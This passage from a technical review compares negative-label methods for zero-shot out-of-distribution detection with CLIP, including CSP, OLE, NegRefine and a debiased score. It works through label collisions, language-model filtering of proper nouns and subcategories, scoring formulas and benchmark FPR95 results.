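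The random pairing of adjectives and nouns affects the results much less than the choice of nouns. Over ten random seeds with all 14 nouns, average FPR95 ranged from 17.33% to 17.71%, with a standard deviation of 0.12 points. FPR95 varied most on Textures, from 24.75% to 26.10%. Because these runs all used the same nouns, their spread doesn't include the effect of noun choice, which moved the average between 17.2% and 22.1%.

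The phrases also make the cut-off less important. When CSP keeps between 10% and 30% of the pool, its FPR95 stays between 17.6% and 18.3%. When it keeps the whole pool, its FPR95 is 22.82%, which is still lower than NegLabel's best result in the same experiment (25.55%). But the phrases don't make up for a poor dictionary. They lowered the error with each of the four dictionaries Chen and colleagues tried, but WordNet 2.0 remained the best, and the full part-of-speech list still gave 24.42%.

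CSP still outperforms NegLabel when most other parts of the test change. It lowers average FPR95 by 6.4 to 9.5 points across nine versions of CLIP's image encoder. With a 100-class subset of ImageNet as the known classes, FPR95 falls from 12.84% to 6.86%. The two methods are practically equal on bird species and pet breeds, where NegLabel makes almost no errors.

Results are mixed when the ID images are unusual. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, toys and other renditions of ImageNet classes, FPR95 falls from 20.63% to 8.92%, with large drops on SUN, Places and Textures. On ImageNet-A, which contains photographs chosen because a standard classifier gets them wrong, average FPR95 falls by 9 points, but more than 90% of that drop comes from Textures. FPR95 on Places hardly changes, at 59.87% against 60.10%.

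CSP's phrases and new prompts also help with misleading objects, not only with scenes and textures. On ImageNet-O, which consists of object photographs that an older classifier confidently mistook for ImageNet-1k classes, CSP lowers FPR95 from 56.65% to 51.50%, though the detector still accepts about half of these images.

### Condensing a list into prototypes

While CSP makes the pool larger, *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (Ding and Pang, 2024) reduces a word list to a few hundred vectors. Its method, OLE, starts with either 11,508 nouns from a public online list or the class names of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which ImageNet-1k was taken. Ding and Pang removed every name that is also a class in the ID or OOD test sets, so the detector couldn't succeed by having the right answer on its list.

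OLE first sorts the text vectors of these names into 500 clusters with a Gaussian mixture model, which treats the vectors as coming from 500 overlapping bell-shaped distributions. The centre of each cluster becomes a prototype that represents all the names in it. Synonyms should end up in the same cluster, which addresses the repetition that Chen and colleagues criticise.

OLE then prunes the prototypes by finding each one's highest similarity to any ID label and keeping the 10% with the lowest values, which leaves 50. This is NegMining with the nearest-label rule, applied to cluster centres instead of words.

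These 50 may lie so far from the known classes that they leave a wide gap in between. To fill it, OLE divides the ID labels into five clusters and picks the 30 labels at the edge of each. It then mixes each of these 150 labels with its nearest prototype:

$$\tilde o=(1-\alpha)\,o+\alpha\,e$$

Here $o$ is the prototype, $e$ is the vector of the ID label and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the mixture always lies closer to the prototype than to the label. The final list has 200 negative vectors, and a quarter of them stand for groups of real names.

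Ding and Pang tested OLE on CLIPN, a version of CLIP with a second text encoder that represents negated prompts. The table shows how each step changes average FPR95 on the usual four collections, starting from the 11,508 nouns:

| Negative vectors added to CLIPN | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None | 31.10% |
| All the nouns | 35.60% |
| Nouns after pruning only | 32.73% |
| Prototypes without pruning | 31.45% |
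| Prototypes after pruning | 26.51% |
| Prototypes after pruning, plus mixtures | 24.12% |

Adding the raw nouns makes detection worse. Ding and Pang attribute this to synonyms of the ID labels and the large number of nouns, which take probability away from the 1,000 ID labels. Clustering and pruning each recover part of the loss, but only the combination outperforms CLIPN alone. The mixtures then lower the error by another 2.4 points, although they move the negative vectors closer to the ID labels, the opposite of what NegMining is designed to do. This is consistent with the earlier finding that the most distant words alone make a poor list.

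The two sources of names perform about equally on average, at 24.12% for the nouns and 25.09% for the ImageNet-21K names, but on iNaturalist the ImageNet-21K names are far better, at 0.89% against 7.61%. ImageNet-21K includes many plants, and although Ding and Pang had removed the exact names of those in iNaturalist, the names of similar plants were again enough.

The method also improves CLIPN when the OOD images resemble the known classes. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes and CIFAR-100 as the OOD images, FPR95 falls from 21.92% to 16.94%. On ImageNet-O, it falls by less than two points, from 54.30% to 52.55%.

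OLE needs no training images and doesn't change any network. It only fits the mixture model to text vectors, once for each word list. But the detector that Ding and Pang tested is not training-free, because it uses CLIPN, whose second encoder had to be trained on a large set of additional data. OLE's 24.12% is slightly lower than NegLabel's 25.40%, but the two results are hard to compare because NegLabel uses ordinary CLIP. Testing OLE's 200 vectors on ordinary CLIP would show how much of its performance comes from the condensed list.

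### Choosing typical words

More recent work has also questioned whether the selected words should be far from the ID labels at all. Peng and colleagues pick words that are typical of the dictionary. For each word, they find its nearest neighbours in the dictionary and compute

$$\mathrm{Rep}(\tilde y_i)=-\log\sum_{j\in N(i)}\|\tilde y_i-\tilde y_j\|^2$$

where $N(i)$ is the set of neighbours and the distances are between text vectors. A word in a crowded region has close neighbours and therefore a high value. The method keeps the words with the highest values.

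This rule avoids the isolated, unusual words that NegMining tends to select. Its weakness is probably repetition, because synonyms are close neighbours and raise each other's values. If the dictionary had many near-synonyms, they would fill the list unless a step like OLE's clustering merged them first.

The rule also ignores the ID labels, so it doesn't exclude words that fit ID images. Peng and colleagues accept this and correct for such words in the score.

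## Finding and removing words that fit the known classes

A method can remove words that fit ID images from the list before scoring any images, instead of correcting the score for them later. Ming and colleagues used this kind of filter in 2022 when they tested a caption-based detector, deleting any noun in a caption that overlapped with an ID label. Such words are harder to find in a list of thousands because few of them exactly match a class name.

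### Kinds of collision

A collision is a negative label that fits ID images. Ansari and colleagues give four examples, all ImageNet photographs that CSP wrongly rejected. The table shows the two best matches from each list, with similarities multiplied by 100. The last column gives the result of the NegLabel formula, computed without grouping from those four labels alone.

| Photograph | Best ID labels | Best negative labels | Kind of collision | Score |
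|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daisy | daisy 31.9, pinwheel 26.2 | blue-eyed african daisy 34.8, african daisy 34.2 | Subcategory | 0.03 |
| Beach | beach 27.5, sandbar 26.1 | costa rica 31.5, tobago 30.6 | Proper noun | 0.02 |
| Bee on a flower | bee 30.2, yellow garden spider 29.1 | tickseed sunflower 31.9, corn marigold 31.2 | Second object | 0.14 |
| Leaf-shaped necklace | necklace 28.9, horse chestnut seed 25.8 | pinnate-leaved item 29.1, velvetleaf 28.9 | Description of shape | 0.32 |

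The beach is not in Costa Rica. Ansari and colleagues suggest that CLIP's training data linked the country's name with pictures of beaches.

Deleting "african daisy" is safe if every African daisy counts as a daisy, because the detector should accept any image the phrase fits. But "tickseed sunflower", which correctly names the flower under the bee, is not safe to delete because the detector may need it to reject photographs of sunflowers. Ansari and colleagues therefore filter out only subcategories and proper nouns, and handle second objects and shapes with an additional score.

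Synonyms are another likely source of collisions, although Ansari and colleagues give no example. An ImageNet classifier normally uses only one name from each class's WordNet synset. The synset for "cougar" also contains "puma", "mountain lion" and "painter", so deleting "cougar" from the candidate pool leaves those names in it. NegMining will usually rank a synonym too low to select it, but its percentile rule can cause it to select one when the class has few close neighbours.

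"Painter" also shows the difficulty with words that have several senses. CLIP encodes the word, not the synset, so the animal and the person who paints share one vector, which is probably much closer to pictures of people than of the animal. Deleting the whole synset would then remove a useful negative label.

Other collisions involve related classes or have no obvious explanation. "Chum salmon" scored higher than the correct name for a coho salmon, and the fern genus "Amauropelta" scored higher than the correct name for a triceratops. A filter that removes subcategories of the known classes should leave both words in the list.

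### The daisy calculation

At a temperature of 0.01, we can give "daisy" a weight of 1 and compare the other labels with it. "Pinwheel" is 0.057 less similar to the photograph, so its weight is $e^{-5.7}$, or 0.003. "Blue-eyed african daisy" is 0.029 more similar and weighs $e^{2.9}$, or 18.2. "African daisy" weighs $e^{2.3}$, or 10.0. The score over these four labels is

$$\frac{1+0.003}{1+0.003+18.2+10.0}\approx 0.03$$

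In another example, Ansari and colleagues give 0.91 as the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, so an image scoring 0.03 would clearly be rejected. Deleting only "blue-eyed african daisy" would raise the score to 0.09, which is still far too low, so the filter has to find every close subcategory.

If the detector divides its negative labels into 100 groups and the two phrases fall into different ones, they can lower the average only to 0.98, and the photograph passes. CSP rejected the photograph, so if CSP used 100 groups, at least eight other groups must also have contained words that matched it well. That is plausible for a daisy, since the dictionary has many names for similar flowers. Ansari and colleagues' filter removed "calendula" as another subcategory of "daisy".

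### Why the more specific name often wins

Ansari and colleagues observe that CLIP tends to give specific labels higher similarities than general ones. Xu, Zhu and colleagues measured a related effect in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Recognition with Vision-Language Models* (2023). They added 820 broader labels, such as "feline", to the 1,000 ImageNet classes and tested how well CLIP picked out the images that belonged under each label. They scored it by mean average precision, which is high when the correct images rank above the others.

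With the broad names, the smaller of the two CLIP models reached 24.9% precision. Replacing each image's similarity to a broad name such as "feline" with its highest similarity to any specific class under that name, such as "leopard" or "lion", raised precision to 58.7%. The specific names worked better for 775 of the 820 broader labels.

The likely reason is that people who post a picture of a leopard usually call it a leopard, not a feline, so CLIP's training data rarely paired the broader word with such pictures. Xu, Zhu and colleagues found that specific names, except the most specialised ones, were more common than broad names in the captions of LAION-2B, a public training set for CLIP-like models. The specific names also tended to help most where they were much more common than the broad name (a correlation of 0.43). Larger models had the same weakness, but a model trained only on ImageNet-21K's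 class labels, which include many broad names, had almost none of it.

This experiment compares images under one label, whereas a collision depends on which label fits one image best. In a second experiment, closer to the daisy case, the same researchers took each photograph, mixed correct one-label texts such as "a photo of a dog" with 100 incorrect captions, and ranked them all by similarity to the photograph. Precision was 55.7% when the incorrect captions came from random images, but 4.5% when they were detailed captions of the same photograph with one object replaced by something not in the picture. CLIP often scores a detailed text with a mistake above a plain, correct one. "Blue-eyed african daisy" can score higher than "daisy" in the same way, even if the picture shows some other daisy.

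More detail does not always help. Very long captions scored lower than ordinary ones, and CLIP was worse at recognising the most specialised classes. Common names such as "african daisy" may therefore be a greater risk than obscure Latin ones, though the example of "Amauropelta" suggests that rare words are not always harmless.

### Asking a language model

Ansari and colleagues call their complete method NegRefine. Its filter starts with CSP's negative labels and applies two checks to each word:

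1. It asks a language model whether the word is a proper noun, like the name of an entity. If the answer is yes, it deletes the word.
2. Otherwise, it uses CLIP's text encoder to find the ten ID labels closest to the word. It asks the language model whether the word is a subcategory of each label in turn, and deletes the word at the first yes.

The filter needs no images. With a shortlist of the ten nearest labels for each word, a list of 10,000 words requires at most 10,000 questions about proper nouns and 100,000 about subcategories. At an assumed rate of 20 answers per second, these 110,000 questions would take about an hour and a half. Without the shortlist, a classifier with 1,000 classes would require up to 10 million questions about subcategories. But the shortlist makes the filter miss a subcategory whose parent class is not among the ten nearest labels.

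The user has to run the filter only once per class list, and it adds no computation when scoring an image. Someone who changes the classes often can also reuse the answers about proper nouns, which don't depend on the classes. They would have to check a dictionary of 70,000 words for proper nouns only once.

Using WordNet's own hierarchy would take even less computation, but Ansari and colleagues rejected it because of errors such as placing "african daisy" beside "daisy". Since version 2.1, WordNet has marked many people and places as individual instances rather than kinds of thing, so their claim that it can't identify proper nouns is too strong. A WordNet lookup could find many proper nouns without a language model.

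Asking a language model whether a word is a subcategory of an ID label can miss synonyms. "Puma" is another name for "cougar," so a model that takes the question literally should answer no. Asking whether the word is "a kind of, or another name for," the ID label would cover both subcategories and synonyms.

Whether a word fits a known class can also depend on what the user means by that class. Calendulas belong to the daisy family, but most people call them marigolds. If the user wants the detector to reject marigolds, "calendula" is a useful negative label and the filter should not have deleted it.

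### What the filter gains

Ansari and colleagues tested the filter on CSP with ImageNet-1k as the known classes. Besides iNaturalist's plants, they used three collections of OOD images that people had checked by hand: OpenImage-O, NINCO, and a set called Clean that draws on 12 older test sets. These are the FPR95 values, in percent, without the additional score:

| OOD collection | CSP | CSP with the filter |
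|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.54 | 1.28 |
| OpenImage-O | 28.94 | 24.93 |
| Clean | 38.75 | 35.37 |
| NINCO | 68.65 | 65.93 |
| Average | 34.47 | 31.88 |

The filter lowers FPR95 on every collection, by 2.6 points on average, and raises average AUROC from 89.97% to 90.95%. CSP pairs adjectives and nouns at random, but the resulting variation is too small to explain these gains. Over ten seeds, Ansari and colleagues found that CSP's FPR95 had a standard deviation of less than 0.2 points on each collection.

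The proper-noun check removed 1,749 words, or 20.6% of the list, and the subcategory check removed 307, or 3.6%. The list therefore started with about 8,500 words. The deleted subcategories included "morchella" (mushroom) and "tandoor" (stove).

Ansari and colleagues tested each check on its own only with their additional score switched on. Average FPR95 was then 31.70% with no filter, 31.09% with the proper-noun check, 30.82% with the subcategory check and 30.12% with both. The subcategory check lowered FPR95 more than the proper-noun check did, while deleting less than a fifth as many words. These figures probably understate how much each check would help plain CSP, because the additional score already corrects some of the same errors.

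The gain from deleting only 307 words also suggests that subcategories had caused problems in many classes, since fixing a single class would barely change the threshold.

The choice of language model made almost no difference to the complete method's average FPR95, which ranged from 30.04% to 30.26% across four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. The largest model was not the best. The models may still have deleted different words, and the additional score may have hidden some of their mistakes, so a user who cares about particular classes should still read the deletions for those classes.

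NegMining's cut-off is still needed with filtering. The complete method's FPR95 is 4.4 points lower than CSP's with the usual 15% of candidates, but only 1.3 points lower with the whole pool. The whole pool contains many more words close to the ID labels, and the two checks probably miss synonyms and related classes among them.

### Does removing proper nouns cost anything?

Ansari and colleagues argue that deleting proper nouns does not harm detection, because a general word such as "island" will probably match an OOD image of Tobago.

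The image can still be rejected if the general word matches it less well than "tobago" did, as long as the word matches about as well as the best ID label. For example, an image might have a similarity of 0.26 to its best ID label, 0.31 to "tobago" and 0.27 to "island", with no other label mattering. Without grouping, deleting "tobago" raises the score from 0.007 to 0.27, which is still low enough to reject the image.

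But "island" may not be on the list. NegMining discards words close to the ID labels, and "island" is probably closer to "beach" and "sandbar" than the name of a particular island is. If "island" is missing and the next-best negative label has a similarity of 0.23, the score rises to 0.95 and the detector accepts the image. The argument holds only if the remaining words cover every OOD image, and choosing distant words doesn't guarantee that.

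With the additional score on, the proper-noun check lowered FPR95 on all four collections by 0.1 to 1.1 points. It also lowered FPR95 on all four when the subcategory check was already in use. The benefit to ID images therefore outweighed any harm on these collections, but some OOD images may still have become harder to detect.

The collections also test the claim only weakly. NINCO's images come from 64 classes and the iNaturalist images show plants, so most of what they contain has a general name. For a detector that must reject photographs of landmarks, famous people or company logos, a proper noun may be the best evidence available. A direct test would be to collect OOD images whose best match is a proper noun, delete those words, and count how many of the images then pass a recalculated threshold.

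Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to delete all proper nouns when the known classes include scenes or buildings and the unfamiliar images are likely to show ordinary objects. If the unfamiliar images are likely to show named places or people, it makes sense to delete only the names that fit a known class, such as "Golden Gate Bridge", which fits ImageNet's class "suspension bridge".

### Close words that are worth keeping

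A stricter filter could delete every word that is close to an ID label, but this would make the detector worse at rejecting images that resemble the known classes. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 such images from ImageNet's validation set. Each had an ImageNet label, but annotators found that it showed something outside the 1,000 classes. One shows a Denison barb, a small fish, which ImageNet had labelled "electric ray".

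A language model was asked for 20 close siblings of every class, such as another breed or a related species, and any that were themselves ID labels were deleted. This left about 19,600 negative labels. Across eight vision-language models, the siblings averaged an FPR95 of 58.6%, against 74.6% for 5,000 words mined from WordNet. The difference was smaller with CLIP-B/16, the model used for most results so far, at 73.4% against 80.2%.

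The order reverses for images far from the known classes, where the WordNet words do better than the siblings. On iNaturalist's plants, the WordNet words had an average FPR95 of 1.2%, compared with 40.4% for the siblings. Over 13 other OOD collections, the two lists together did slightly better (46.8%) than WordNet alone (47.2%) and much better than the siblings alone (58.3%).

A filter should therefore delete "african daisy" if it is a kind of daisy but keep the names of similar flowers that are not daisies. Rozumnyi and colleagues removed only exact ID labels, so their list probably still contains synonyms and subcategories. That may be why more siblings eventually stopped helping. FPR95 on their images was about 59% with 20 to 40 siblings per class but 60.9% with about 74 per class, which included all the siblings from ten runs of the language model.

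### Moving a word to the other list

A word that fits a known class can also be evidence that an image is ID. If "african daisy" and "blue-eyed african daisy" counted as ID labels, they would raise the daisy photograph's four-label score to 1 instead of lowering it.

*ClusterMine* (Adaloglou, Asker and colleagues, 2025) uses unlabelled ID images to sort the whole dictionary into ID labels and negative labels. It groups the images by visual similarity and finds the best-matching dictionary word for each one. The most common word in each group becomes an ID label, and all other dictionary words become negative labels. A word that matches only a few images in a group is not chosen for that group, while "costa rica" would become a harmless ID label if it were the most common match in a group of beach photographs.

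Adaloglou and colleagues report an average FPR95 of 25.3% for ClusterMine and 35.3% for NegLabel with 40,000 words, using a larger CLIP model and six OOD collections. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of moving words, because ClusterMine also replaces the official class names. ClusterMine isn't zero-shot either, because it needs ID images. But a user could find subcategories with a language model and move them to the ID list without any images, then compare the result with deleting them.

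### How to audit a list

Most of an audit needs only the two word lists. The cheapest checks come first:

1. Delete exact copies of the ID labels, ignoring capitals, hyphens and plurals. Then look up each class's other names in WordNet and delete those whose main meaning is the class. "Puma" should go if "cougar" is a class, but "painter" should stay.
2. Search for negative labels that end in an ID label. This finds "african daisy" and "blue-eyed african daisy" in seconds. It also finds "ant lion", an insect and not a lion, so someone should read the matches before deleting them.
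3. For each class, list the five negative labels closest to its name and read them. This takes at most 5,000 comparisons for 1,000 classes. Start with classes that have few close neighbours, such as "daisy", because the percentile rule protects them least. A single ranking of the whole list could fill the top places with dog breeds and hide the problem with daisies.
4. Ask a language model about subcategories and synonyms, using the ten nearest ID labels for each word. Read the deletions for the most important classes, and restore words for things the detector should reject.
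5. Check proper nouns, beginning with places if the classes include scenes and with landmarks if they include types of building.

Checking the word lists alone can't uncover most of the other collisions. Nothing in the meaning of "Amauropelta" suggests a triceratops, and reading words one at a time can't show that hundreds of weak matches will together outweigh the correct label. A language model might predict that bees often appear with flowers, but it can't predict how strongly CLIP will match a particular photograph to "tickseed sunflower".

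The user can find these collisions with a sample of ID images, even without class labels, by scoring the images, taking the lowest-scoring ones, and counting how often each negative label is the best match. A few hundred images will show which words collide with many classes, but finding a word that collides with only one class requires several images of that class. The user can delete a frequent match if it is a subcategory or synonym of a known class, but should keep it if it names something else in the picture, like the flower under the bee.

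## Correcting the score for collisions that remain

Some negative labels fit ID images but are worth keeping, like "tickseed sunflower" for a photograph of a bee, so the score has to correct for them. Ansari and colleagues add a term that tests whether an ID label describes part of the picture. Peng and colleagues instead subtract an estimate of the weight that comes from such labels. Both report lower error than NegLabel, though Peng and colleagues' gain probably comes mostly from choosing different negative labels.

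### Joining two labels in one phrase

CLIP learned from captions, which often describe several things at once. A phrase that names both the bee and the flower should therefore match the photograph better than the name of the flower alone. NegRefine tests this for each image in four steps:

1. It finds the five ID labels and the five negative labels most similar to the image.
2. It joins every ID label to every negative label with "and", which gives 25 phrases such as "bee and tickseed sunflower".
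3. It compares each phrase with its negative label alone, using a softmax over the two.
4. It keeps the highest of the 25 results.

If $t_{ij}$ is the phrase made from ID label $i$ and negative label $j$, and $s$ is the cosine similarity to the image, the matching score is

$$S_{\mathrm{MM}}(x)=\max_{i,j}\frac{e^{s(x,t_{ij})/\tau}}{e^{s(x,t_{ij})/\tau}+e^{s(x,\tilde y_j)/\tau}}$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two similarities. With similarities multiplied by 100 and a temperature of 0.01, a phrase whose similarity is $d$ higher than its negative label's scores $1/(1+e^{-d})$. If the two similarities are equal, the score is 0.5. In the bee photograph, "tickseed sunflower" has a similarity of 31.9 and "bee and tickseed sunflower" has 34.4, a difference of 2.5, so the score is 0.92. For the leaf-shaped necklace, the similarity rises from 29.1 for "pinnate-leaved item"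 to 34.0 for "necklace and pinnate-leaved item", which gives a score of 0.99.

The formula does not compare the phrase with the ID label alone, so an ordinary ID image can also score well. Suppose a daisy photograph has a similarity of 30 to "daisy", 22 to its best negative label and 27 to the phrase that joins them. The phrase describes the photograph less well than "daisy" does, but its similarity is 5 higher than the negative label's, so the photograph scores 0.99. This is useful because a term that gave high scores only to images with two matching labels would penalise most ID images.

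NegRefine needs more computation per image than NegLabel, which encodes all its texts in advance. The 25 phrases depend on the image, so the text encoder has to run on them when the image arrives. Every possible phrase could be encoded in advance, but pairing 1,000 ID labels with the roughly 6,400 negative labels left after filtering gives 6.4 million phrases, whose vectors would take up about 13 gigabytes at standard precision. Storing vectors only as their phrases come up would take less space if the same pairs recur.

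### What a weight of 2 does

The final score adds the matching score to the NegLabel score with a weight of 2:

$$S(x)=S_{\mathrm{NegLabel}}(x)+2\,S_{\mathrm{MM}}(x)$$

The highest possible value is 3, and the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images is 2.85. An image therefore passes only if

$$\big(1-S_{\mathrm{NegLabel}}\big)+2\big(1-S_{\mathrm{MM}}\big)\le 0.15$$

As a result, neither score can compensate much for the other. Even with a perfect matching score, an image needs a NegLabel score of at least 0.85 to be accepted as ID. Without the matching term the threshold was 0.91, so at this setting the term can change the decision from reject to accept only for ID images that scored between 0.85 and 0.91. Ansari and colleagues show two ImageNet photographs that the term corrected, with gains of 6.24 and 4.79, and both must have scored in this range.

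The term can also reject images that NegLabel would accept. An image with a perfect NegLabel score still needs a matching score of about 0.925 to pass, and therefore a gain of about 2.5. The phrase "bee and tickseed sunflower" is right at that limit, so the bee photograph probably needs a better phrase among the other 24 to pass. Ansari and colleagues give an example of an OOD image from NINCO that NegLabel wrongly accepted. Its gain is 1.58 and its matching score is 0.83, so its total can be at most 2.66, and the new score rejects it.

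This arithmetic is an inference from the published thresholds. It also applies to the ID images that Xu and colleagues found were rejected because many moderate negative labels added up. Such an image may well have a high matching score, since its ID label scores higher than any single negative label. But if the combined weight of the negative labels has pushed its NegLabel score below 0.85, the matching term can't prevent the rejection.

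The exact weight matters little. With the filter on, average FPR95 over the four test sets is 31.88% without the term, 30.61% with a weight of 1, 30.12% with 2, 30.41% with 3 and 30.48% with 4. The published weight of 2 gives the best result on the same images used for the main result, but the four weights differ by less than half a percentage point, so any tuning on those images can't have inflated the main result much.

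### Whether longer phrases help OOD images too

Ansari and colleagues argue that adding an irrelevant ID label to the negative label should leave the similarity unchanged or lower it, so an OOD image would score at most 0.5. But in their OOD example, adding an ID label raised the similarity by 1.58, which gave the image a score of 0.83.

One reason may be that detailed texts often score highly even when a detail is wrong, as in the caption experiment by Xu, Zhu and colleagues. "X and Y" is also closer in form to CLIP's training captions than "X" is.

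Taking the highest of 25 results also raises the scores of OOD images. If the 25 gains were independent and varied around zero with a standard deviation of 1, the largest would average about 2.0, which gives a score of 0.88. The real effect should be smaller because the phrases share labels, so their gains are not independent. Some inflation is unavoidable, but it does no harm as long as ID images gain more.

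Ansari and colleagues don't report the average gain for OOD images, but they do compare several versions of the term. All rows below use the filter, and those with a matching term give it a weight of 2:

| Matching term | Average FPR95 |
|---|---|
| None | 31.88% |
| Best of 25 phrases (NegRefine) | 30.12% |
| Best of 25, without exponentiation | 30.90% |
| Best of 25, difference in similarity instead of softmax | 36.35% |
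| Average of 25 | 38.89% |
| Sum of 25 | 49.00% |
| One phrase, from the top label on each list | 36.86% |
| Best of 4 phrases | 31.94% |
| Best of 400 phrases | 30.63% |

Averaging fails because most of the phrases describe even an ID image badly. For example, "yellow garden spider and corn marigold" doesn't describe the bee photograph. The sum is 25 times the average, so it is just as poor a measure and also outweighs the NegLabel score. The difference in similarity has no upper limit, so one large gain can outweigh the NegLabel score too.

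The single-phrase version is closest to the bee example, but it does 5 points worse than using no matching term. On iNaturalist's plants, FPR95 rises from 1.28% to 7.63%. The term improves the average (30.59%) only once it uses three labels from each list, or nine phrases. This casts doubt on the explanation that the term detects two things in one picture. With more labels, the phrases include weaker negative labels, which are easier to outscore, so the term may measure whether any of the top ID labels adds something to any of the top negative labels. That evidence is still useful, but less specific than the bee example suggests.

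A simple control would distinguish the two explanations by replacing the ID label in each image's phrase with a random ID label and measuring how much the similarity rises. If random labels often raise it by 1 or 2, the method should subtract that amount before scoring.

### Results on four cleaner test sets

With ImageNet-1k as the known classes and CLIP-B/16, NegRefine has the lowest FPR95 on all four collections that Ansari and colleagues used to test the filter:

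| OOD collection | NegLabel | CSP | CSP with matching term | NegRefine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 1.54% | 1.74% | 1.47% |
| OpenImage-O | 28.62% | 28.94% | 26.23% | 23.85% |
| Clean | 41.22% | 38.75% | 35.26% | 33.18% |
| NINCO | 68.70% | 68.65% | 63.57% | 61.96% |
| Average | 35.11% | 34.47% | 31.70% | 30.12% |

NegRefine's average AUROC is 91.79%, compared with 89.97% for CSP and 89.33% for NegLabel. Over ten random seeds, the standard deviation of its FPR95 is at most 0.41 points on every collection, so chance doesn't explain the gains.

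The matching term alone lowers CSP's average FPR95 by 2.8 points, about as much as the filter alone (2.6 points). Together they lower it by 4.35 points, about a point less than the sum, so they correct some of the same errors. The matching term helps most on NINCO and slightly worsens results on iNaturalist, where there was little left to correct.

CSP would do better on these collections with a longer list than the standard 15% of its pool. Its lowest average is 32.98%, with 60% of the pool, and NegRefine's lowest is 29.71%, with 40%. When each method uses its best list length, NegRefine's lead falls from 4.35 points to 3.3.

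NegRefine also outperforms CSP with other versions of CLIP. Across the nine that Ansari and colleagues tested, its average FPR95 is between 3.1 and 5.5 points lower. With CLIP-L/14, for example, NegRefine averages 24.25% and CSP 29.55%. On photographs newly collected to match ImageNet's classes, the lead is 4.7 points. NegRefine is less successful on the paintings and toys of ImageNet-R, where it beats CSP (22.72% against 24.11%) but not NegLabel (22.27%).

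NegRefine's extra steps can worsen detection when the set of classes is small or narrow. On 200 bird species, average FPR95 rises from 0.14% to 0.35%, and on a 10-class subset of ImageNet, NegRefine is slightly worse than CSP. Both methods make so few errors on these tests that the difference hardly matters. On a harder test, which uses a 99-class subset of ImageNet with images from ten other ImageNet classes as OOD, NegRefine lowers FPR95 from 44.35% to 40.99%.

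Ansari and colleagues also tried a purely visual way to handle pictures with several objects. CLIP-B/16 divides an image into a 14 by 14 grid of patches and produces a vector for each. They computed the NegLabel score for every patch and added the highest to the whole image's score in place of the matching term. NegRefine had a higher AUROC at every weight they tried. One reason they give is that patches can't help with the necklace, which is a single object that fits two labels. Another is that CLIP's training matched captions to the vector of the whole image, so the patch vectors are less reliable.

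### Subtracting the words that fit

Peng and colleagues start from the dictionary as a whole. Suppose that a share $\pi$ of its words fit ID images and the rest are true negative labels. For any image, the average weight of a dictionary word is then a mixture:

$$A=\pi B+(1-\pi)C$$

Here $A$ is the average of $e^{s/\tau}$ over the whole dictionary, $B$ is the average over the fitting words and $C$ is the average over the true negatives. The detector needs $C$ but can't compute it directly, because it doesn't know which words are true negatives. Rearranging gives

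$$C=\frac{A-\pi B}{1-\pi}$$

In an invented example, a dictionary has 100 words. Ten of them fit a daisy photograph and have a weight of 1 each, and the other 90 have a weight of 0.01 each. The average weight is 0.109. Subtracting $0.1\times1$ leaves 0.009, and dividing by 0.9 gives 0.01, which is the correct average for the true negatives, obtained without identifying which words fit.

The ideal score compares the total weight $P$ of the ID labels with $\lambda C$, where $\lambda$ sets how many average negative labels count against them. Inserting the expression for $C$ gives the debiased score:

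$$S=\frac{P}{P+\lambda C}=\frac{\frac{1-\pi}{\lambda}P}{\frac{1-\pi}{\lambda}P+A-\pi B}$$

The subtraction needs accurate estimates. If the user in the example had guessed a share of 0.2, the result would have been $0.109-0.2=-0.091$, a negative average weight.

Peng and colleagues estimate $A$ from 12,000 WordNet words, split into 100 groups as in NegLabel. They have no list of fitting words for estimating $B$, so they simulate one. They take the text vector of each ID label, add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 in every dimension, and rescale the vector to length 1. They set $\pi$ to 0.5, which would mean half the dictionary fits the known classes. That seems far too high for the usual dictionary, but they report that performance is stable over a wide range of $\pi$.

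### Results of the debiased score

On the usual four collections, with the same CLIP model and prompt as NegLabel, the debiased score lowers average FPR95 from 25.40% to 22.37% and raises AUROC from 94.21% to 94.52%. Peng and colleagues' main results table leaves out CSP, although they cite the paper. Its published results on the same benchmark are in the last column:

| OOD collection | NegLabel | Debiased score | CSP |
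|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 1.91% | 1.78% | 1.54% |
| SUN | 20.53% | 16.90% | 13.66% |
| Places | 35.59% | 32.13% | 29.32% |
| Textures | 43.56% | 38.67% | 25.52% |
| Average | 25.40% | 22.37% | 17.51% |

CSP does better on every collection, by almost 5 points on average, so the debiased score was not the best training-free result when it appeared. CSP also uses more prompts, but in earlier ablations they accounted for only about one point of its gain. The gap is wider on ImageNet-R, where the debiased score has an average FPR95 of 18.44% and CSP has 8.92%.

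However, the improvement over NegLabel is consistent. It is between 1.7 and 3 points with three other versions of CLIP, 3.7 points with the part-of-speech list as the dictionary, and 5.3 points with the list of common English words. It also appears with all four altered versions of ImageNet. For the black-and-white sketches, the table lists an FPR95 of 68.46% on Places, which would be 30 points worse than NegLabel. This must be a misprint for 38.46%, which fits the printed average.

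### Why the subtraction changes so little

The simulated fitting words are almost exact copies of the ID labels. In 512 dimensions, the noise rotates a text vector by about 1.3 degrees and changes its similarity to an image by about 0.001. For the earlier daisy photograph, the similarity of "african daisy" was 0.023 higher than that of "daisy". To match that difference, the noise would have to change the similarity by 23 times its typical amount.

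Let "daisy" have a weight of 1 again, and ignore the other ID labels. The average over 1,000 simulated words is then $B\approx0.001$, and half of that is 0.0005. "African daisy" has a weight of 10, so in a group of 120 words it alone raises $A$ by 0.083. The subtraction removes less than 1% of that increase, which it is meant to correct.

The following derivation generalises this example. It is an inference from the published formula, and Peng and colleagues do not discuss it. Since the simulated words nearly equal the ID labels, $B\approx P/K$, where $K$ is the number of ID labels. Write $c=(1-\pi)/\lambda$ and let $r_g=A_g/P$ be the average weight of the words in group $g$ relative to the ID labels. Dividing the debiased score by $P$ in the numerator and denominator gives

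$$S_g\approx\frac{c}{c-\frac{\pi}{K}+r_g}$$

NegLabel's score for the same group is

$$\frac{1}{1+|g|\,r_g}$$

where $|g|$ is the number of words in the group. Both scores depend on the image only through $r_g$, and both fall as $r_g$ rises, provided that the denominators are positive. They therefore rank images in the same order within a group, so with a single group the subtraction would leave AUROC and FPR95 practically unchanged.

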